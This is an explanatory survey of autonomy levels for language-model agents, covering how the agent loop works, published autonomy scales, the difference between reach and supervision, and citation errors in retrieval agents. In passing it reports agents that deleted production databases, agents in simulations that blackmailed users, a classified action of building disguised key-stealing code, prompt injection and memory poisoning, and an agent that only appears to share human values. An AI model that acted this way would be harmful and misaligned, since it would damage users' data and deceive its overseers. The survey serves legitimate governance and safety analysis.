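# Levels of autonomy in AI agents built on language models, and how the severity of failure changes with each level

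## What an AI agent is and what its autonomy consists of

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, receives their results and continues towards a goal that a user has set. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces more text. To build an agent, developers give the model tools, which are functions it can call to do things such as search the web, issue a refund, run a shell command or click a mouse. A second program carries out the calls. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software, search through documents and operate desktop applications.

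*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement over the word "agent" back to the 1970s and finds that it continues among the companies that sell agents. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, stresses that the model directs its own process and picks its own tools. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from December 2024, distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer has fixed the order of the steps in code, whereas in an agent the model picks each next step based on the result of the previous one.

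### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It starts when a user types a request. The harness then assembles a prompt. The harness is the program around the model that runs its tool calls, keeps its context and enforces permissions. The prompt contains standing instructions, a description of each available tool, a few facts about the computer and, last, the user's request. The description of the shell tool, which runs typed commands on the computer, gives the tool's name, a sentence on what it does and the details the model may fill in: the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit.

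The harness sends this prompt to the model, and the model returns either a message for the user or a tool call. A tool call is only structured text, such as the name of the shell tool followed by a command that prints a file, and it changes nothing on the computer by itself. The harness reads the call, runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which may return another command or retry one that failed. The cycle stops when the model produces a message instead of a tool call, and control returns to the user. Developers often add a cruder stop, such as a maximum number of rounds.

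Codex engineers call everything from the user's request to the agent's closing message one turn. According to Bolin, a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, so a person may type one sentence and not have a natural opportunity to respond until several hundred actions later.

The text that the model receives at each round is its context. The model can draw only on this text and what it learned in training. The context has a maximum length. When a Codex conversation passes a set threshold, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version so that work can continue, and details from early in the task may be lost.

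Tool results also enter the same context as the user's instructions. OpenAI's interface labels each item with a role, and a developer's text takes priority over a user's, but the model still has to work out from the text what counts as an instruction, and it can get this wrong. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools, write that language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has planted in a web page, an email or a calendar entry. Such planted text is called a prompt injection when the model wrongly treats it as instructions.

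Because the harness executes every call, it can also refuse or delay one. An approval gate is a point at which the agent must wait for a person's consent before acting. A harness may not restrict every tool in the same way, though. Codex runs its own shell tool inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks a command can touch. The sandbox does not cover tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol, so those tools have to enforce their own limits.

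### Autonomy, reach and capability

An agent's autonomy is how much it does without a person's involvement. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a decision that developers make, and they use two examples to show why it should be distinguished from what the agent can do. The first agent's only tool is a calculator. It runs continuously in the background of an application and does large numbers of calculations unsupervised, so it has high autonomy even though it can affect almost nothing. The second agent can do far more with its many tools, but it has less autonomy because it asks its user for feedback before continuing.

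The second agent differs in its reach, which is everything its tools, credentials and network access allow it to affect. Feng, McDonald and Zhang use "agency" for something close to this. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, uses "action space". The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same term, and its definition includes the agent's tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with.

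A list of tool names tends to understate what an agent can access. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can open files in a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser with the user's login, or a tool for running code if the user has supplied an access token. Access also depends on how tools are combined. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol point out that a tool for searching email is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. If the same session also includes a tool that reads untrusted web pages and another that sends data out, an attacker who controls one of those pages has a way to access the mailbox.

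Capability, the third quantity, is how well the agent can perform tasks if allowed to try. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework written at ExxonMobil, compares agents with employees, who may be able to do a job but still need a signature first. The company rated one of its agents, which does data engineering, at a high level of capability but deliberately limited it to a lower level of permitted autonomy. The framework also allows for the opposite case, in which a weaker system gets more freedom within a narrow task.

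Usage data from Anthropic suggest that autonomy in practice also depends on more than a model's capability. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked before it stopped. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas one would expect a jump with each new model if capability alone had driven it. The researchers conclude that people give the models less autonomy than the models could handle. Turn length is a rough proxy for autonomy, since a faster model finishes the same work sooner. Still, the finding fits the researchers' view that autonomy is a property of a deployment and not of a model, because the user's habits and the product's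 settings also shape it.

An agent's authorization scope is what the user has permitted it to do, which may be much narrower than its reach, meaning what it is able to do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that can compose a valid order to a stockbroker, although its permissions forbid placing one. If only a written instruction prevents the order, it will go through whenever the model disregards or misreads that instruction.

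Anthropic's researchers also had Claude score 998,481 individual tool calls by outside customers, from 1 to 10, for risk and for autonomy, and then averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Some of the groups at the extremes were these:

| Kind of action | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Automated checks on a system's health | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Watching email and alerting operators to urgent messages | 1.7 | 7.5 |
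| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Moving sodium metal and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Building disguised code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |

"Risk" here means how bad the consequences would be if the action went wrong. The table shows that a nearly harmless task can run with almost no human direction and that a hazardous one can stay under close direction. It does not show how risk and autonomy are related on average. The scores are also open to question. Claude rated cryptocurrency trading as less risky than displaying a medical record, which some people would dispute. The researchers could not tell real trades from simulated ones, and they suspect that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests.

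### One request at three levels

If an employee of an online shop types "sort out this customer's late order" to an AI agent, what the agent does depends on which of three kinds it is.

A retrieval-and-respond agent only fetches information and answers questions, and a person takes any resulting action. For a late parcel, it looks up the order, may also check the shop's policy on delays, and reports that the parcel has been in a depot since Thursday and qualifies for a refund of the delivery charge. An employee then decides whether to pay the refund. If the agent has read the wrong order, the mistake does no damage until somebody relies on it.

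A bounded-action agent changes things in the world through a fixed set of tools whose possible effects a developer can list in advance. Anthropic's guide describes customer support agents of roughly this type, with tools that pull up order histories, issue refunds and update tickets. Issuing a refund is a consequential action, one that changes something a person cares about outside the agent's own workspace. The agent calls the refund tool with an order number and an amount, and it may refund the wrong order, refund too much or issue the same refund twice. But a developer can list these errors in advance and build the tool to reject any sum above the price of the order.

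An open-domain agent has general tools and a multi-step goal, and nobody can list its possible effects in advance. If it had the shop's mailbox, a browser and write access to the order database, it might email the carrier, file a claim on the carrier's website, correct the customer's address and dispatch a replacement. This is much closer to what the employee meant by "sort out". The same tools would also let it email every customer in the mailbox or overwrite the whole order table, even if no designer intended to make either possible.

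The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) arrived at similar groups after a workshop with about 140 experts. A table in its *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, released in August 2025, sorts agents by whether their tools can only read, can write under constraints, or can write freely, and by whether they work in trusted or untrusted surroundings. Answering from a trusted document collection is read-only, using a single application's interface is constrained writing, and controlling a whole computer is free writing. The two groupings differ on the browser, which NIST counts as constrained and Stein counts as a general-purpose tool. Stein's choice seems better for an agent signed in to accounts on the open web, because it can do whatever those accounts permit on any site it visits.

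Developers have been moving towards tools that let agents do more. Stein catalogued 177,436 publicly available agent tools and tracked downloads for those with download records. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, and general-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50%. The trend is clear, although the sample leans towards software developers and downloads measure installations, not whether agents used the tools.

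The three levels differ mainly in reach. Autonomy often increases with reach, because long tasks with general tools are tedious to supervise step by step, but it doesn't have to. The shop could require its open-domain agent to ask before every email and database change, and could let the refund agent work through ten thousand tickets overnight unsupervised. Anyone who compares the levels without separating reach from autonomy will attribute to autonomy effects that come from the tools.

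### Severity and frequency

Severity is how bad a failure's effects are, judged by their size, the number of people affected and whether anyone can undo them. The United Nations' 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights judge the severity of a company's impact on people by nearly the same measures, which they call scale, scope and "irremediable character". A failure can be severe by one measure and mild by another. If the open-domain agent wipes the order table, it affects thousands of customers, yet a good backup may restore the data the same day. If it emails one customer's home address to a stranger, only one person is harmed, but nobody can take the message back. Reversibility depends more on the setting than on the type of action. As Zheng and colleagues note, a programmer can roll back an agent's change to a code repository, while a command to an industrial chemical process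 may be impossible to undo.

How often an agent fails is separate from how severe each failure is. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so two agents can carry equal risk for different reasons. An order-status agent might get one answer in twenty wrong and waste a few minutes each time, while an agent with database access might go wrong once in a hundred thousand tasks but take the shop offline. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample appeared irreversible. That is reassuring about frequency, but it still amounts to about 8,000 calls, and the percentage doesn't measure how much damage any one of them could do.

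It also matters whether a failure has caused realized harm, meaning harm that a real party suffered, or whether researchers have only shown that it could. Stein cites examples of both. Agents in live use have deleted production databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and agents in simulations have blackmailed their users.

Many writers hold that danger grows with autonomy. Anthropic's researchers cite a 2025 paper by Mitchell and colleagues that opposes building fully autonomous agents because risk increases with autonomy. Zheng and colleagues address severity more directly, writing that as autonomy increases, failures become harder to reverse and contain. However, the scope of the task also widens at each level of their scale, from a single local job to a whole organisation, so the wider scope could explain worse failures at the top as well as the lack of supervision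 could.

The severity of failure may rise from retrieval to bounded action to open-domain work. If it does, the cause could be the agent's greater reach, the number of actions it takes before a person can step in, or the speed of those actions and the difficulty of reversing them. The cause determines what a cautious operator should do. If reach drives severity, a shop should remove its agent's write access to the database before considering how often an employee checks in. If unsupervised steps drive it, the agent can keep its access, and the shop's money is better spent on approval gates.

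## Published scales of agent autonomy compared

Testing whether failures become more severe as autonomy rises requires a scale that ranks agents by autonomy. Researchers have published at least seven such scales since 2023, and the same agent can rank near the top of one and near the bottom of another.

### Undersea vehicles and cars

Levels of automation are older than software agents. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote operation of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and listed ten ways to divide the work between the operator and a computer. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer does the whole job without direction. They added that the machines needed for full autonomy did not yet exist.

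Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave a shorter version of the list. At level 5 the computer carries out a suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a limited time, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. They also split a job into four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A retrieval-and-respond agent automates the first two and leaves the action to a person.

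The best-known scale is for cars. SAE International, an engineers' association, defines six levels in its standard J3016, starting from level 0, which has no automation. At level 2 the car steers and accelerates, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, with a driver ready to take over. At level 4 it needs no driver under those conditions, and at level 5 it needs no driver anywhere.

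Researchers in other fields have adapted these levels. *Data Agents* (2026) presents levels 0 to 5 for software that manages and analyses data, and *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) has three levels for medical agents. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) adapts the driving levels to large research facilities. At its level 4, an agent gains active control of hardware, and ownership of the risk passes from the human operator to the framework that validates the agent.

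The analogy with driving is incomplete, however, because AI agents vary much more than cars in what they can affect, depending on their tools. A car at level 2 and a car at level 5 can both steer, accelerate and brake, and either can hit whatever is on the road. SAE therefore had little need to grade what a car could affect, apart from limiting where it may drive itself.

### Scales made for AI agents

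*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the essay by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, has five levels, each named after the user's role. Its authors illustrate them with a single agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents. A user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, the tools and the computer stay the same at every level, and only the user's part changes:

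- **L1, operator.** The user plans the research and calls on the agent for search queries, summaries or bits of code.
- **L2, collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it and keeps some of the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any point.
- **L3, consultant.** The agent does most of the work and asks for the user's expertise and preferences. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over directly.
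- **L4, approver.** The agent comes back only when it is stuck, lacks a password or needs consent for a consequential action.
- **L5, observer.** The user can read a log and press an emergency off switch, and has no other control.

As of June 2025, Feng, McDonald and Zhang placed Microsoft Copilot at L1, OpenAI's Operator at L2, GitHub's Copilot Agent at L3 and the coding agent Devin at L4. Their L5 examples include Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, so the top level includes an agent that can affect little outside a game. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, adopted the five levels.

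The ExxonMobil framework also ranks agents by what people do. Zheng and colleagues describe the person at the five levels of allowed autonomy, A1 to A5, as "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off". An agent at A1 does one local task when a person calls it, and an agent at A2 only advises. At A3 the agent carries out whole workflows, but each action needs approval, a way to reverse it or some other means of limiting the damage. At A4 nobody approves individual steps, and at A5 people write policies beforehand and the agent makes the decisions. A separate capability scale runs from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that can run an entire operation.

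*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much of the program's flow the model controls and illustrates each level with a line or two of code. In a "simple processor", the program only prints what the model returns. In a "router", the model's answer determines which of two programmer-written branches the program follows. At the "tool call" level, the model picks a function and its inputs. In a "multi-step agent", the model also decides whether to take another step, as in the agent loop of Codex. At the highest level, a "fully autonomous agent" writes new code and runs it.

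The paper defines full autonomy in two ways that don't quite agree. Any model that creates and executes new code qualifies under its table of levels, but the definition in its introduction also requires the code to go "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent confined to a sandbox meets the first definition but arguably not the second.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving levels to agents in general. At A.0 the system can do only what its principal (the person or group it acts for) dictates. At A.2 it handles a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take control. At A.3 it does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything alone in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it needs no oversight.

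They score three other properties separately: the complexity of an agent's goals, the generality of its skills, and its "efficacy", which is the closest any of these scales comes to measuring reach. Efficacy depends on how much the agent can change, from nothing to nearly everything, and on whether its environment is simulated, mediated by people, or physical. Complete control of a simulation and a constrained role in the physical world both score E.3. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both score A.3 for autonomy, but AlphaGo scores E.1 for efficacy and Claude scores E.3.

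Many software agents do not fit the grid well. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the world only through people, and in a physical environment, it handles tangible objects. An agent that deletes a production database does neither. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the grid as a rough heuristic and suggest that it may need to include speed, scale and reversibility.

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) mainly grade systems by their capability on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that performs well across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They also list six levels of autonomy: no AI, then AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and an agent. A search engine is a tool, and a language model that summarises documents on request is a consultant. Greater capability makes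 higher levels of autonomy possible, although designers may choose a lower one. They estimate that full autonomy probably requires a system that outperforms at least 99% of skilled adults at most tasks. Their definition of full autonomy also assumes that the system acts in line with human intentions and consults people when necessary.

Level names are easy to confuse across scales. In the scale by Morris and colleagues, the AI is the consultant and waits until a person calls on it. In the scale by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, the user is the consultant and the agent runs most of the project. "Consultant" therefore ranks below "collaborator" on the first scale and above it on the second.

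*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adapts the AGI levels into its own five-level scale and links security threats to it. Level 1 agents, such as bots that answer frequently asked questions, follow scripts, keep no memory and pose little risk. Level 2 agents, such as the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, have limited memory and planning, which expose them to prompt injection. Level 3 agents, such as the early open-source agent AutoGPT, plan, act through tools and adjust their plans. New threats at this level include misuse of tools and memory poisoning, in which false information enters an agent's stored memory and influences later tasks. Level 4 agents also revise their own strategies, so an error can reinforce itself. Level 5 is a hypothetical lifelong assistant with human values, and the threat is that it could appear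 to have those values without actually having them.

This scale adds memory, tools and reflection in a fixed order, but a developer can combine them in any way. An agent with no lasting memory but an administrator's password could do more damage than a reflective agent that can only search documents. The top level also includes good values, which are not a degree of autonomy. An agent that runs unsupervised and behaves badly does not clearly fit level 5 of this scale or of the scale by Morris and colleagues.

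### How the scales match the three levels of agent

The table below shows where retrieval-and-respond, bounded-action and open-domain agents fall on each scale. The placements follow the published definitions where these are specific enough, and the examples where they are not.

| Scale | Retrieval-and-respond | Bounded-action | Open-domain | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng, McDonald and Zhang | Any level | Any level | Any level | No clean mapping |
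| Zheng and colleagues, allowed autonomy | A1 or A2 | A1, or A3 and above | A3 and above | Partial: mostly separates advice from action |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Tool call or multi-step agent | Tool call or multi-step agent | Multi-step or fully autonomous agent | Partial: separates only agents that run their own code |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | Any level above A.0 | Any level above A.0 | Any level above A.0 | No clean mapping |
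| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, efficacy | E.0 or E.2 | E.2 or E.3 | E.3 or E.4 | Partial: right order, with overlaps |
| Morris and colleagues | Levels 1 to 4 | No example | Level 5 | No clean mapping |
| Su and colleagues | Level 1 or 2 | Level 2 | Level 3 or 4 | Closest, though by example more than by definition |

Retrieval has two efficacy scores because the source is inconsistent. The grid gives E.0 to any agent that only observes, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give E.2 to ChatGPT-3.5, which could only converse, because its answers influence what people do. The higher score seems right for an agent whose user may act on a wrong answer. The problem with Morris and colleagues' scale is that its examples up to level 4 supply information, text or entertainment, and none resembles a refund agent.

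NIST's read-only, constrained-write and free-write groups fit the three levels better than any row of the table, because they leave the user's involvement out.

### One coding agent under two permission settings

Suppose a programmer runs a coding agent on a laptop and can choose between two settings. The agent plans its own work, edits files and runs shell commands, including programs it has just written. In the first setting, it waits for approval before every edit and command. In the second, it never asks for approval, and the programmer can only read the log or stop it. The agent has the same reach in both settings because the model, tools and credentials are identical.

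*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that could send email, manage files and run shell commands, rates those agents at L2 on the six-level scale that Mirsky proposed in 2025. They fall short of L3 because it requires an agent to recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person. The coding agent's placement in the table is based on the assumption that it lacks this skill too. Several of the other placements are judgement calls.

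| Scale | Asks before every action | Never asks |
|---|---|---|
| Ten levels, in the version of Parasuraman and colleagues | 5 | 7 or 8 |
| Feng, McDonald and Zhang | L1 or L2 | L5 |
| Zheng and colleagues, allowed autonomy | A3 | A4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | A.2 | A.4 or A.5 |
| Morris and colleagues | Level 3 or 4 | Level 5, if it also behaves as intended |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, efficacy | E.3 | E.3 or E.4 |
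| Mitchell and colleagues | Fully autonomous | Fully autonomous |
| Su and colleagues | Level 3 or 4 | Level 3 or 4 |
| Mirsky, as described in *Agents of Chaos* | L2 | L2 |
| Zheng and colleagues, capability | C4 | C4 |

The scales differ most in where they place an agent that must consult its user before every action. Feng, McDonald and Zhang would put it near the bottom for that reason, though it doesn't fit L1 neatly, because an L1 user also does the planning. In Mitchell and colleagues' table, the same agent is at the highest level, with "System" listed as in control, although the programmer can block every command.

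The scales differ because they measure different things. The ten levels, the roles in Feng's essay and ExxonMobil's levels of allowed autonomy all describe what a person does, so changing the permission setting changes the level. Mitchell's scale describes which decisions the model makes inside the program. Adding an approval gate to the harness doesn't change the level, because the model still makes those decisions. Su's levels, Mirsky's levels and ExxonMobil's capability scale describe what the agent is able to do, which doesn't depend on permission either. Morris and colleagues combine the person's role with capability.

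A scale based on the user's role and one based on the agent's ability can rank the same behaviour in opposite directions. If a developer taught the coding agent to notice when a task was beyond its ability and call the programmer, it would rise from L2 towards L3 on Mirsky's scale, because knowing when to ask for help is a skill. But it would fall from L5 to L4 or lower on Feng's scale, because its user would be more involved.

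Only the efficacy grid comes close to measuring reach, but its score can also change with the permission setting. The agent's effects count as mediated if they require a person's decision, so they are mediated when the programmer approves each command but not when commands run without approval.

These differences affect what one can conclude about severity. With Feng's scale, a researcher can keep the tools fixed, as the essay's example does, so any increase in severity from L1 to L5 would have to come from the user's reduced involvement. On Mitchell's scale, an agent gets to the top level by gaining the ability to run arbitrary code, so its reach normally grows with its level, a weakness shared with ExxonMobil's levels. Mitchell and colleagues claim that risk rises with autonomy, but their evidence cannot separate the effect of greater reach from that of less supervision. It consists of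 product descriptions, surveys and earlier research, with no count of actual failures by level.

### Measuring an agent's level

A scale is of limited use unless different raters give the same agent the same rating. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried rating agents by reading their source code, which is inexpensive and avoids the risk of damage during a test. They examined ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. Three raters scored each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two concern impact: the actions the system can take and the environment it runs in. The other three concern oversight: how the agents' interactions proceed, how often the agents consult a person, and how well people can observe them.

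Much of the scoring depends on settings in the code. AutoGen's `human_input_mode` setting has three values. Under "always" the agent asks for human input after every step, under "terminate" it runs until it meets a stopping condition, and under "never" it does not wait for human input. Other settings determine whether the agent may execute code and whether that code runs in a Docker container, a common kind of sandbox. If the coding agent on the laptop were an AutoGen application, switching between its two permission settings would move its score for consulting a person from lower to higher and leave the other four scores unchanged.

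Two of the ten applications show why separate scores are useful. GPT-Academic can execute arbitrary code with access to the internet and the local machine, but it always consults its user. AutoTx has only preconfigured tools in a protected environment and never consults its user. A single autonomy score would have to rank one above the other. Cihon and colleagues instead report the attributes side by side, which shows that GPT-Academic has more reach while AutoTx has more autonomy.

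Their grades for actions (conversation only, preconfigured tools, and arbitrary code) are also close to the three levels of agent. But the grades don't separate reading from writing, because a search tool and a refund tool would both count as preconfigured.

The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.65 for consulting a person but only 0.30 for actions, so the method was least reliable on one of the attributes that matter most for reach. One reason is that developers can add custom tools or further frameworks, and AutoGen's own settings do not show what those can do. Ten applications are also too few to establish how the method would perform on agents in general.

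Code inspection can also mislead raters about human supervision. In some systems, one agent talks to the user while several others work without human input, so a rater who sees that a person is involved may overestimate how much that person controls. The code may also show that an agent asks for approval, but not how much each approval covers. Cihon and colleagues leave open whether an agent that asks only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that asks after each mouse click.

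Feng, McDonald and Zhang object that code does not capture how an agent and its user interact, and they propose an "assisted evaluation" instead. An evaluator picks a set of tasks and a threshold for success, then runs the agent with no help. An agent that reaches the threshold is rated L5. Otherwise, a user joins in and approves or rejects its actions, as at L4. In further rounds, the user gives advice and then collaborates more closely, until the agent succeeds. The least user involvement it needed to succeed determines its level. The result could support an autonomy certificate, in which an outside body states the highest level at which the agent may operate.

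The level assigned to an agent depends heavily on the threshold. For example, an agent that completes 70% of the tasks alone, 76% with approvals and 85% with advice is L3 if the threshold is 80%, but L5 if it is 70%. The procedure also takes a lot of work, since classifying an agent as L1 requires five rounds unless the evaluator starts from a good guess. Feng, McDonald and Zhang offer the procedure as a sketch and report no trial of it.

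A more basic problem is that the essay treats autonomy as a design decision, while the evaluation measures how much help the agent needs. The two give different levels for an incompetent agent that never asks its user for anything. In use, it is L5 because its user only observes. In the evaluation, it succeeds only with a lot of help, so it is rated L1 or L2. The unsupervised agents most likely to go wrong would therefore get the lowest levels, which look the safest. An agent could also pass a round while deleting unrelated files, unless the benchmark checked for side effects.

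Usage records, such as the turn lengths Anthropic published for Claude Code, show how long agents run under the settings people choose. But the records are available only after release, and usually only to the company that operates the agent.

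## Retrieval and response: how a wrong answer becomes harm

Of the three kinds of agent, a retrieval-and-respond agent can do the least, so its failures should be the mildest if severity rises with each level. AI search engines and many customer service chatbots work this way. So do "deep research" systems, which search the web for several minutes and write a long report with citations. None of them can issue a refund or delete a file, so their typical failure is a wrong answer.

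### From a question to a cited answer

Most of these agents use a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Software finds text that seems relevant to a question and places it in the model's context, and the model writes an answer from it.

Suppose a customer of the online shop asks its assistant, "My parcel is a week late, do I get the postage back?" The model first turns the question into a search query, such as "refund for late delivery". If the query is poor, every later step relies on the wrong material. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives an example in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Asked about MCP, which usually stands for Model Context Protocol, a model that doesn't know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence". A search tool therefore can't fully make up for what the model doesn't know.

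A search engine then compares the query with an index of documents, which developers have usually cut into short passages. Keyword search scores a passage by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Embedding search converts the query and each passage into long lists of numbers and scores a passage by how similar the two lists are, so "postage" can match "delivery charge". Both methods measure how closely a passage resembles the query and don't check whether it is true, so the shop's refund policy from two years ago, which uses almost the same words as the current one, will score about as well. The engine can also miss the right page, for instance because nobody added it to the index.

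The system keeps only the highest-ranked passages, so the ranking determines which sources the answer can draw on. Two studies of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results, disagree about whether this step favours good sources. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. The overviews cited only 44.4% of the top five ordinary results and favoured commercial health publishers such as WebMD over universities and government bodies. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and found that the cited sites were more credible on average than the first page of results as a whole. The top three ordinary results, however, were slightly more credible than the overviews' sources, so a person who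 reads only the first few links would not have found more credible sources through the overview.

Next, the harness adds the chosen passages to the prompt. A passage can lose its meaning when software cuts it from its page, for example if the sentence "this does not apply to sale items" ends up in the next passage. Passages can also contradict each other. Xu and colleagues found an overview that gave 2024 as the release year of Dan Levy's film *Good Grief*, although its cited sources disagreed on whether it was 2023 or 2024.

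The model then writes the answer using the passages and what it learned in training, and nothing forces it to stick to the passages. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines where errors enter three open-source deep research systems, in which several agents pass notes to an orchestrator agent, which assembles the final report. The researchers sampled up to ten sentences per agent on each of 20 research tasks, and a language model checked each sentence against the material the agent had received. An error could be an invented claim or a missing or incomplete citation.

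Agents made few errors when they handled one document at a time and many more when they combined several. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 3.8% of the extracts taken from single documents were faulty. The error rate was 62.0% for summaries of all the documents that a query returned, and 70.8% for the notes that the next agent wrote from those summaries. The orchestrator, which works later in the process, introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of the final-report errors were inventions and the rest were citation mistakes. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, did worse. Inventions made up 95% of its final-report errors, and its orchestrator often cited a source for a precise statistic that it had made up. The automatic checker matched human judgement on only 76% of a 50-sentence sample, so the percentages are uncertain, but the gap between handling one document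 and combining several is too large for checker error to explain.

Finally, the agent adds citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes citations to sources that don't exist from citations to real sources that don't support the claim. A program can often detect the first kind by trying the link, but somebody has to read the page to detect the second.

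### How often the cited page supports the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error. They gave 14 models a web search tool and research questions from a set of 130, then extracted each cited claim from the models' reports and fetched the page it cited. A program tested whether the link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and supported the specific facts. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the language model's judgements by hand to calibrate it.

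For the 11 proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of cited pages were on topic. The share of claims that the cited page supported was lower, ranging from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who clicks a citation will usually find a working page about the right subject, and may not check whether it supports the claim.

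Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls two of the models could make before writing. The table shows the percentage of cited claims that the sources supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

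This experiment increased the agent's autonomy but not its reach. With 150 calls the agent could affect no more than with two, but it did more between the user's question and its answer, and its claims became less reliable. Errors became more frequent, though not necessarily more severe. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. Longer research may also lead a model to make more detailed claims, which are harder to support, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may do better.

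The two studies of Google's overviews reached very different error rates. Xu and colleagues split the overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. In most of these cases, no cited page mentioned the claim. A cited page contradicted 2.7% of all claims. The researchers did not collect text from social media and video sites, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim they could have supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the cited page supported 56.7% of the cited statements in the health overviews they studied (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%).

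The types of question and the methods of checking probably explain much of the difference. Over half of the trending searches were about sport, while the health questions averaged 44 words and came from HealthBench, a set of realistic medical conversations that OpenAI built for testing models. Xu's team also checked each claim against every page that the overview cited, so a claim with the wrong citation could still pass. Checking a claim only against its own citation is stricter and more relevant to readers who click the link beside a statement. Readers who never click depend more on the statement being true, and Agnoli and colleagues found no correlation between how well an overview's sources supported it and how accurate and complete it was by physicians' criteria. Overviews without any citations scored about as well as the rest.

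The physicians' criteria come closer to measuring potential harm. For 2,065 of the questions, doctors had listed in advance specific inaccurate or dangerous claims that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews made at least one of them. One claim to avoid was that blood levels should be checked every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of the 413 overviews on questions that called for emergency care, 94.9% referred the user with suitable urgency and about 21 did not. A language model graded the overviews, though it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

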